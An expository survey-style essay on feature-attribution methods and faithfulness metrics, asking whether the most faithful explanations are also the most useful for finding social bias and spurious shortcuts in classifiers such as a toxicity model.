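# Does the Faithfulness of Feature-Attribution Explanations Predict Their Usefulness for Finding Bias and Spurious Correlations?

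## Attribution explanations and the biases they are meant to expose

Feature-attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) contributed to it. Auditors use the scores to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a person's race or the tag a hospital prints on its X-rays. Dozens of methods exist and they often disagree about the same prediction, so an auditor has to pick one. The natural choice is the most faithful method, the one whose scores most accurately represent how the model uses the input. Researchers long assumed that this method would also be the best at exposing bias.

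Suppose a classifier reads online comments and outputs the probability that each is toxic. Someone posts "The Muslim family next door is cooking again." The classifier outputs 0.81 and flags the comment. Changing "Muslim" to "Christian" lowers the output to 0.22, so the decision depended on a single identity word. An auditor who has not tried the swap runs two attribution methods on the original comment. Method A does well on the standard tests of faithfulness but gives "Muslim" a score near zero. Method B does worse on those tests but ranks "Muslim" first. The auditor can safely choose a method by its faithfulness results if cases like this are rare, but she needs another way to choose if they are common.

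Some commercial classifiers resemble the toy classifier. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services frequently relied on group words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and other content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and they missed hate speech written in coded language. Outside auditors can only send text to such a service and read the verdict, so they can't use several of the methods, which need access to the model's internals.

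### How attribution methods compute their scores

The model's score for one class, here "toxic", is f(x), and the features of the input are x₁, …, x_d. An attribution is a list of d numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out most of the common methods in one notation.

The simplest attribution method is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the score changes with a tiny change in feature i. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. Its known weakness is saturation. When the classifier's confidence is already very high, its score can be flat around the input, which gives even a decisive word a gradient near zero.

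Input times gradient multiplies a feature's value by its gradient, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. This is a first-order estimate of what the feature contributed compared with an input of zeros, and the estimates add up exactly to the change in output only for a linear model. The method is crude, but researchers still use it on language models. *ABLE* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions, scoring each token of the question for its effect on the log-probability of each answer, partly because one pass per sample takes little compute.

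Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by starting somewhere else. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for missing information (for text, often a row of mask tokens or zero vectors). The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Software approximates the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 steps. The feature scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. DeepLIFT, a related method that takes less compute, also needs a reference input. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the reference and passes the differences back to the input.

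Occlusion removes or masks one feature and records the drop in the score, f(x) − f(x without i). A positive value means that the word pushed the comment towards "toxic". Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients, so it works on a commercial service that returns a score, but it requires one query per word.

LIME also works from the model's outputs. It makes many copies of the comment with random subsets of words masked, collects the model's score for each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which words were present. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and its coefficients are the attributions. The user has to choose the number of copies. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000.

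SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. The features join the input one at a time in random order, and a feature's score is its average effect at the moment it joins:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all sets of other features, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. Computing the Shapley values exactly takes 2^d evaluations, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP therefore estimates them from a sample of masked inputs, using a regression much like LIME's but with different weights. The user must also choose how to represent absent features, either by replacing them with reference values or by averaging over values that plausibly go with the rest of the input. These choices give different Shapley values when features depend on one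 another.

Attention explanations, by contrast, use weights that the model already computes. A transformer (the architecture behind current language models) computes how much each token's representation draws on every other token, and an attention explanation treats these weights, which are never negative, as importance scores. As Sarpong and Commey recount, critics have shown that quite different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction, so the weights alone do not establish which tokens mattered.

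Two more methods are used mainly with images. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, which removes much of the speckle from a raw gradient map. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of a late convolutional layer by the gradient of the class score, then adds the weighted maps into a coarse heatmap of image regions.

These definitions can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function f = x₁x₂, which fits the toy classifier well enough. Suppose the toxicity score rises by 1 only when "Muslim" and "family" both appear, with x₁ and x₂ each equal to 1 when its word is present and 0 when it is absent. For a comment with both words, the scores are as follows:

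| Method | "Muslim" | "family" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, input times gradient, occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with neither word | ½ | ½ |
| SHAP, baseline with neither word | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with "Muslim" only | 0 | 1 |

Every row is correct for its own comparison. In the last row, the baseline already contains "Muslim", so the word does not change along the path and gets an attribution of zero, even though the classifier would have passed the comment without it. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from that zero that the classifier ignores the word. Explanations also disagree widely on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

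### From a vector to one number per word

A text model turns each token into an embedding, a vector with hundreds of coordinates, and gradient-based methods return a score for every coordinate. An auditor wants one score per word and so has to combine the coordinate scores. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the two usual ways to do this. For coordinate scores u₁, …, u_m, the mean is (u₁ + … + u_m)/m, and the L2 norm is √(u₁² + … + u_m²).

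If an embedding has only two coordinates and "Muslim" receives the scores (0.5, −0.5), the mean is 0 and the L2 norm is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. The same explanation therefore makes the word look irrelevant under the mean and important under the norm, yet many papers mention which one they use only in passing. The sign of the mean distinguishes a push towards "toxic" from a push away from it, but opposite scores cancel, and taking the absolute value of the mean afterwards does not fix this. The norm avoids the cancellation but loses the sign, so (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) both have a norm of about 0.71, although their means are 0.5 and −0.5.

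Which pooling method makes more sense depends on what is being pooled. With input times gradient, the sum over coordinates is the dot product of the embedding and its gradient, which estimates the word's total contribution. Bastings and colleagues and *ABLE* both pool this way. The mean is that sum divided by m, so it ranks words identically, and the cancellation is a legitimate part of the estimate. The mean is harder to defend for the plain gradient, because it measures what would happen if all coordinates of the embedding rose by the same amount, and there is no reason to think that any change of wording does that. The norm of the gradient at least has a clear meaning. It is the fastest rate at which the score could change if the embedding moved in any direction.

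Bastings and colleagues list earlier papers that pooled gradients by the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), by the L2 norm and by the mean, so two studies of "the gradient method" may have tested different explanations. They also show a film-review sentence in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the L2 norm of the gradient, the lowest from input times gradient and from LIME, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients, although all four methods were applied to the same classifier, a version of the language model BERT. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names would not know what to conclude from these scores.

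### Spurious correlation and social bias

Two overlapping ideas explain why "Muslim" is the wrong thing for the classifier to rely on. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The stock example is a classifier that should tell waterbirds from landbirds but learns to use the background instead, because waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. That correlation exists in nature, but others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

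On this definition, a model's internals alone can never show that a feature is spurious. Someone classifying habitats, for example, would call the background relevant and the bird spurious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) accept the same consequence in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They define a spurious signal as one that encodes the label but has no meaningful connection to the process that generated the data, which takes domain expertise to judge. Ordinary accuracy tests don't help much either, because the trouble starts when the distribution shifts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on new data from the same distribution.

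Social bias involves harm to people. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) defines it as stereotypical associations between social groups and certain attributes, and the unequal treatment that results. The toy classifier shows both problems at once. Abusive comments often target Muslims, so the word "Muslim" and the toxic label often appear together in the training data, and the classifier then labels a harmless remark about a family's cooking as toxic. Either problem can also occur without the other. A hospital tag may be a shortcut without wronging any social group. And if gender did predict repayment in a bank's records, the bank might still have good reason to keep it out of a credit score.

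Bias also has two levels, which are easy to confuse. Individual unfairness is the change in a single prediction when the social group in the input changes, as in the swap from "Muslim" to "Christian". Group unfairness is the difference in error rates between groups over many inputs. Wang and colleagues compute a rate for each group, such as the false positive rate (the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags), and add up the groups' distances from their average. If the rates are 12% for comments about Muslims and 6% each for comments about Christians and Jews, the average is 8% and the disparity is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 points. Unlike the swap, which needs no labels, this calculation needs a correct label for every comment.

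A classifier's individual unfairness can fall while its error rates become less equal across groups. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, BERT had an average individual unfairness of 3.17 for race. When they trained it with extra copies of the comments in which they had swapped the identity words, that figure fell to 0.50, meaning the classifier had become much less sensitive to those words. But the disparity in false positive rates rose from 0.50 to 5.88, and the disparity in false negative rates rose from 10.04 to 18.45. An attribution explains one prediction, so it bears more directly on individual unfairness, and a low score on "Muslim" is weak evidence that error rates are equal.

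### Four audit tasks

"Finding bias" covers at least four jobs, which differ in what the auditor knows beforehand and in what she needs from the scores.

Flagging biased predictions is the narrowest task. The auditor has a list of sensitive tokens, meaning words that name or mark a social group, and wants to know which of a model's decisions about comments depended on them. She ranks the comments by the attribution on those words and reads the highest-ranked first. If a comment contains several sensitive tokens, Wang and colleagues use the score with the largest absolute value. The scores only have to put one model's comments in roughly the right order.

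Confirming a suspected shortcut requires evidence about the model as a whole. Suppose a radiologist suspects that an arthritis detector relies on the hospital tag. Adebayo and colleagues advise collecting images that contain the tag and computing attributions for the class that the tag predicts. If the attributions highlight the tag, they support the suspicion, provided that the method does not also highlight the tag for a model that does not use it. Checking this requires such a model, which auditors in the field will often not have.

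Discovering a shortcut that nobody has thought of is harder. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a finished arthritis detector without any hint that it depends on the tag. A heatmap can highlight the tag only if she inspects images that contain it, and she must then notice the highlight and see that it makes no medical sense. With text, she may not know which words to watch. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that roughly half of the comments that the language model GPT-4o wrongly judged toxic contained no offensive term, so a list of swearwords would not have led an auditor to them.

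A company that wants to deploy the fairest of several candidate classifiers has to compare models. It might average the attribution on sensitive tokens for each candidate and choose the one with the lowest average. This works only if attribution scores are comparable across models, and they may not be. Doubling all the raw scores that a classifier computes before it turns them into probabilities also doubles every gradient of those scores, but doesn't change any verdict of "toxic" or "not toxic". The order of comments by attribution within that classifier stays the same, but the classifier's rank among the candidates may change.

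## What counts as a faithful explanation

To choose the most faithful method, an auditor has to measure faithfulness, which she can't do by looking at the highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Suppose a classifier flags a comment containing a swearword and the word "Muslim". It would still flag the comment without the swearword, but not without "Muslim". Highlighting the swearword is plausible, because readers expect swearwords to matter, but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that looks sensible but doesn't reflect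 how the model reached the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject several tests of faithfulness. People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. Comparing the highlights with words marked by human annotators has a similar flaw, because annotators mark the words the model should use rather than the words it does use. Checking whether explanations improve users' decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking explanations more and so do better at their task, even though the highlights don't show which words the model used. This contrived example shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful,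 so the two must be measured separately before anyone can test whether they are correlated.

Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to be unfaithful on some input, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no, which is roughly what a faithfulness metric does.

### Removing words and watching the score

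If an explanation is right about which words matter, taking those words out should change the model's score. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, turned this idea into two formulas that many later studies use. Let x be the full text, R the set of highlighted words, and f the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

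sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness counts as faithful because removing the highlighted words weakened the prediction. So does low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly reproduced it. An attribution method scores every word instead of selecting a set, so DeYoung and colleagues take the k highest-scoring words, where k is the average length of the passages that annotators marked in that dataset. To avoid depending on a single k, they also average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

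The two formulas can disagree about a very ordinary comment. Suppose it contains two insults, A and B, and an identity word, C, and the classifier gives it a toxicity score of 0.9. The insults are redundant, so either one does most of the work of both. One explanation highlights A and another highlights C:

| Highlighted word | Score without it | Score with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
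|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (insult) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C (identity word) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Highlighting C is more faithful by comprehensiveness, while highlighting A is more faithful by sufficiency. Removing A barely changes the score because B is still there, but A alone is enough to give a text a fairly high toxicity score. C alone isn't enough, but it adds 0.3 to the score of a comment that already contains insults. An auditor looking for bias needs the explanation that highlights C, but if she chose between the two by sufficiency, she would get the one that leaves C out.

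The two metrics disagree because of redundancy between words. If each word added a fixed amount aᵢ to the score, for a total of T, then highlighting only word i would give a comprehensiveness of aᵢ and a sufficiency of T − aᵢ. The word with the higher comprehensiveness would always have the lower sufficiency, so the metrics would never disagree about two highlights of the same size. Jacovi and Goldberg call the idea that words contribute independently the linearity assumption. They note that heatmap explanations depend on it, but they don't endorse it.

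How much this matters depends on how close the methods' scores are. In the *ERASER* results, the gradient beat attention on comprehensiveness but lost to it on sufficiency in five of the seven datasets. Some of those gaps were small, such as 0.217 against 0.226 for sufficiency on a set of commonsense questions. LIME beat both methods on both metrics in six of the seven datasets. The results also show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, attention agreed with the annotators' highlights better than the gradient or LIME did. But removing its top-ranked words lowered the score by only 0.036 on average, hardly more than removing random words (0.029), while removing LIME's lowered it by 0.213.

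### Curves, predictions and sums

A deletion curve uses the whole ranking. The evaluator removes features from the most important to the least and plots the model's score as they go. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) gives the usual summary, the area under the curve:

deletion = ∫₀¹ f(x with the top fraction θ removed) dθ

A smaller area under the deletion curve counts as more faithful, because it means the score dropped sharply early on. Some papers instead report the average drop, called the "area over the perturbation curve" (AOPC), for which larger is better. An insertion curve adds features back in order of importance, so an early rise counts as more faithful.

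In the insult example, suppose B behaves exactly like A, the remaining words contribute nothing, and the comment scores 0.1 without A, B and C. Removing the insults first and C last gives scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.5. Removing C first gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, an average of 0.55. A lower average counts as more faithful, so the ranking with the insults on top does better on the deletion curve, although C did better on comprehensiveness for the single top word, which is also measured by removing words.

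Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treats the attributions φ as numerical predictions. The evaluator draws random changes I to the input, uses the attributions to predict how far the score will fall, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

When the changes are word removals, I·φ is the sum of the removed words' attributions. A score of zero is perfect, but which attributions score zero depends on which changes the evaluator samples. If she removes one word at a time from the insult comment, the perfect attributions for A, B and C are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. If she removes two at a time, they are 0.35, 0.35 and −0.05. The identity word, C, goes from having the largest attribution to having a slightly negative one, even though the model, comment and metric are the same.

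Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the perturbations change single features slightly, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. If they set single features to zero, it is occlusion, once multiplied by the feature values. If they remove random sets of features under a particular weighting, it is the Shapley value. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best.

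Completeness is an axiom that Integrated Gradients satisfies by design, but evaluators sometimes also use it as a test. It is equivalent to zero infidelity when the only change considered is replacing the input with the baseline. With a baseline that lacks all three words, attributions for the insult comment must add up to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The Shapley values, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, pass. So would 0.8, 0 and 0, which is a terrible explanation, because completeness constrains only the total and not how it is divided among the words. The occlusion scores add up to only 0.5 and fail, though each correctly gives the effect of removing one word.

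Other tests check whether an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly. They rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Stability isn't enough by itself because, as Yeh and colleagues note, an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score.

### Three choices inside every metric

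Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define these conflicts precisely. Two metrics are "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model score and some input, they rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. The insult example already shows this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove it for every pair among comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, using a single model with four yes-or-no features and three attributions. Each attribution ranks first on a different metric, and the one with zero infidelity ranks last on the other two. The model is also fairly ordinary, in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

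To explain the conflicts, they split a metric into three choices. The evaluator decides which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment), and how to combine the results (the aggregation). They rewrite eight published metrics in this form, including these:

| Metric | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
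| Comprehensiveness | Highlighted words removed | Large fall in score | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only highlighted words kept | Small fall in score | One comparison |
| AOPC | Top-ranked features altered step by step | Large fall in score | Average over steps |
| Infidelity | Random changes from a chosen distribution | Fall matches the attributions' prediction | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced by a baseline | Larger falls for sets with larger total attribution | Correlation |
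| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Features outside the top set altered | Little change either way | Average over set sizes |

Shanklin and colleagues see faithfulness as a shared but "incompletely specified" relation between a model and an explanation. They reject the views that researchers disagree because they have rival concepts of faithfulness or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and a highlight doesn't specify one. Highlighting C might mean that the prediction depends on C, or that C is enough to produce it. In the insult comment, the prediction depends on C, but C isn't enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation's use should determine which claim it makes, and they illustrate this with the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

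This seems right about the insult comment, where better measurement would not reconcile the two metrics. The argument against rival concepts is weaker, because the framework only allows tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. We should therefore expect every metric in it to share the same standard of accuracy. The framework excludes a rival concept, on which a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation.

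In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) measured how closely faithfulness metrics agree for models that read documents such as forms and receipts. They ran 13 attribution methods on eight datasets and four models, and checked whether different metrics ranked the methods alike. AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and two other removal-based metrics correlated strongly with one another. Sensitivity-N, which removes random sets of features, correlated moderately with these five, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity showed no correlation with the other metrics.

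The metrics therefore agree more than the proofs might suggest, at least for average rankings of methods. But some of the agreement may come from the set-up. The removal-based metrics all replaced features with the same baseline values, which the attribution methods also used. Occlusion came out as the most faithful method overall, as one would expect when both the method and the tests replace features with the same values. The missing correlations for monotonicity and infidelity reflect a failure to separate the methods more than disagreement with the other metrics. Monotonicity was zero most of the time, and infidelity (in a version that adds noise to the baseline) was nearly identical for almost every method. Saifullah and colleagues conclude that neither was usable in their setting. Even metrics that correlate strongly across datasets can rank methods in opposite orders on individual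 comments, which are what an auditor reads.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing words can change the classifier's score even if those words didn't matter, because the altered comment can be unlike the comments in the training data. For example, a comment might be reduced to one insult in a row of mask tokens. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, and the problem affects all the removal-based metrics above.

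In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took an image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68% and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information that a classifier needs was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

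Hooker and colleagues address this problem by retraining, in a method they call ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator computes attributions for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the top-ranked pixels (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them), trains new networks from scratch on the modified images and measures their accuracy. A sharper fall in accuracy indicates a better attribution method. Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put the useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until all the useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed. On real images, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking.

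ROAR has drawbacks besides its computing time. Each retrained network is a different model from the one that the attributions explain, and it can learn to use whatever information remains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature has been removed. Suppose an audited toxicity classifier relies on the word "Muslim" and an attribution method correctly ranks that word first. After the word is removed, a retrained classifier could rely on "mosque" instead and lose no accuracy, so the correct ranking would not improve the method's ROAR score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions.

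Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that Hooker and colleagues misdescribe the problem. They argue that for one trained model, the score clearly fell because the features were replaced. They say the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. They give the example of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in that training, so the model's output depends largely on its initial weights and on settings such as the random seed. An attribution or metric that uses this output partly measures the effects of those weights and settings.

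They propose showing the model damaged inputs during training. Each training batch contains every text twice, once whole and once with only 5% to 50% of its words left, under the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. It is a good option for a developer, but an auditor who receives a finished classifier can't use it without changing the model she is supposed to audit. She can still choose carefully what replaces the removed features. Saifullah and colleagues replaced random features with several candidate values and kept the values that disturbed the model least, which for text meant the mask token.

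To find out how far strange inputs distort the metrics, one needs a model whose workings are already known. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built one for *AttributionLab* by setting a network's weights by hand. It counts the pixels of certain colours in an image and outputs the most common colour, so the right attributions are a matter of record. One version ignores unfamiliar colours and another reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric's ordering of attribution methods and the true ordering:

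| Metric | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three metrics got worse, and insertion became useless. Insertion reached only 0.42 even with the well-behaved network, so strange inputs aren't its only problem. This is one artificial image task, and the exact figures probably won't carry over to text. People can also inflate sufficiency scores deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) presents concrete ways to do this by exploiting the difference between masked and ordinary inputs, which should worry anyone who relies on a vendor's own figures.

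### Planting the answer in advance

Other researchers avoid these difficulties by planting a feature in the training data and making the model depend on it. Because they know in advance that the model uses this feature, they can check whether the attributions point to it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) did an early version of this for images, training models so that the relative importance of certain features was known.

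The hard part is making sure the model uses the planted feature. Even if a watermark added to medical images matches the diagnosis perfectly, the model may ignore it and keep using the medical signs. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reassigns labels to weaken the link between the original features and the diagnosis, so that the model can reach high accuracy only by using the watermark.

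Bastings and colleagues do something similar for text. They invent tokens that occur nowhere in a dataset, insert them into copies of real examples, and label each copy according to the inserted tokens. The simplest shortcut is a single token. In harder versions, two tokens determine the label only when both are present, or their order determines it. The altered copies enlarge the dataset by 20%. On a test set where every text contains the shortcut, a classifier trained on this mixture must be right nearly every time, while one trained on the original data must do no better than chance. Their classifiers reached at least 99.7% accuracy, against 50% for the controls, so nothing else in the texts could have revealed the label.

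They then compute what they call faithfulness metrics. One is precision@k, the share of the k top-ranked tokens that were planted, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. If a single planted token ranks first in 80 of 100 comments, precision@1 is 0.8. The other is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to find all the planted tokens.

This doesn't break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human answer keys, because the key records what the model does, not what people think it should do. But the key can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so the key would have penalised an attribution method that correctly ignored the centre. They therefore set their own network's weights by hand. This objection is weak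 for a single planted token, since it is hard to see how a classifier could pass the check of Bastings and colleagues without using that token, but it is stronger when a shortcut has several parts.

An auditor may suspect that a classifier relies on a particular token and want to confirm it with attributions. The most useful method for her is the one that most often ranks that token at the top, which is what precision@k measures. Under this definition, faithfulness and usefulness for confirming the planted shortcut are the same number, so they would correlate perfectly whatever the experiment found. A planted-shortcut study therefore can't by itself show that one predicts the other.

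The coincidence holds only for that shortcut in a model known to use it. A program that always highlighted the planted token, without using the model at all, would have perfect precision. But it wouldn't be faithful, because it would also highlight the token for a classifier that doesn't use it. Adebayo and colleagues warn about this kind of false alarm, and Yang compares attributions between pairs of models partly to catch such errors. A method that succeeds with an invented token may also still fail with the word "Muslim", which has a meaning and interacts with the words around it.

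To test whether faithfulness predicts usefulness, a study has to score the same explanations on both, for instance by measuring their comprehensiveness and how well they expose a bias. The result may depend on which faithfulness metric the study uses. For the insult comment, the explanation that exposes the identity word is more faithful by comprehensiveness but less faithful by sufficiency.

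## The case that faithful explanations are the useful ones

People who expect the most faithful method to find the most bias rarely spell out why. Their argument seems to go like this:

1. A model is biased when its output depends on a feature that it should ignore.
2. A faithful attribution gives high scores to the features that the output depends on and low scores to the rest.
3. An auditor can therefore tell from the attribution whether the output depends on the feature it should ignore.
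4. Faithfulness metrics rank attribution methods by how accurately they pick out the features that the output depends on.

It follows that the method with the best faithfulness score is the best at detecting bias. The toy classifier makes this seem obvious. Its score for the text about the family's cooking depends on the word "Muslim", so a faithful explanation has to rank that word highly, and an auditor who reads the explanation will notice it. A method that misses the word should do badly on comprehensiveness, because removing its top-ranked words would hardly change the classifier's score.

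Wang and colleagues describe a long-standing belief among researchers that biased predictions become easy to spot once explanations show a model using sensitive features. Policy documents also link explainability to fairness. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability in one survey also address fairness. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) gives the example of credit regulations, which justify explaining adverse decisions to consumers as a way to prevent discrimination. Colin, Fel and colleagues observe in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) that measuring faithfulness has become the main way to evaluate attribution methods, even though it involves no users.

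Some evidence supports the belief. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which LIME showed that a biased model relied on gendered words, and another in which SHAP gave gender and race high importance in biased models. In a third, on synthetic medical data, features with higher importance scores were associated with larger disparities in performance. All three suggest that attributions can expose a bias, but they don't show whether a more faithful attribution would have exposed more of it.

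### Wolves, huskies and snow

Much of the optimism goes back to *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Colin and colleagues credit it with the first evaluation of whether explanations are useful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier and tested whether people could work out what was wrong with it. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

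Twenty-seven graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier was right about eight of them, but it called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

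| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes, but the explanations may not be their only cause. Twelve students had already thought of snow, presumably because the two mistakes suggested it. All 27 answered twice about the same photographs, and there was no control group, so some of the thirteen who changed their answers may have done so just because they looked again. The students also saw explanations from only one method, so the experiment can't show whether a more faithful method helps more. Colin and colleagues later ran a similar test with several methods and separate groups of participants.

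Ribeiro and colleagues compared methods on both faithfulness and usefulness, but with simulated users. To measure faithfulness, they trained simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words per review, so they knew exactly which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. The main alternatives were a greedy procedure, which keeps removing the most influential word until the prediction changes, and Parzen, which takes gradients of a simpler model that approximates the classifier.

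To measure usefulness, they added ten artificial features that correlated with the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests with almost equal validation accuracy, one of which was clearly better on the test data. A simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and picked the forest that relied on those features for fewer predictions.

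LIME came first in both comparisons, as the argument predicts, but the other two methods swapped places. Parzen recovered about as many of the known words as the greedy procedure on one type of classifier and substantially more on the other, yet it was only slightly better than chance at picking the right forest. The greedy procedure did well enough that Ribeiro and colleagues also compared it with LIME in an experiment with people. This is weak evidence either way, because the two comparisons used different kinds of classifiers and three methods are too few to establish a correlation.

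The experiment with people supports the argument better. Participants compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism, and chose the one they thought would work better in the real world. One classifier was more accurate on the original test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). That classifier relied on accidental clues such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training documents, nearly all of them about atheism. Participants were good at picking the better classifier with either method's explanations, but did better with LIME's. So the more faithful of the two methods was also the more useful, on a task quite similar to comparing candidate models in an audit.

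### Necessary, sufficient or predictive

The claim that faithful explanations are the useful ones could mean that an explanation must be faithful to be useful, that a faithful explanation is always useful, or that the more faithful of two methods is likely to be the more useful. People often confuse these claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

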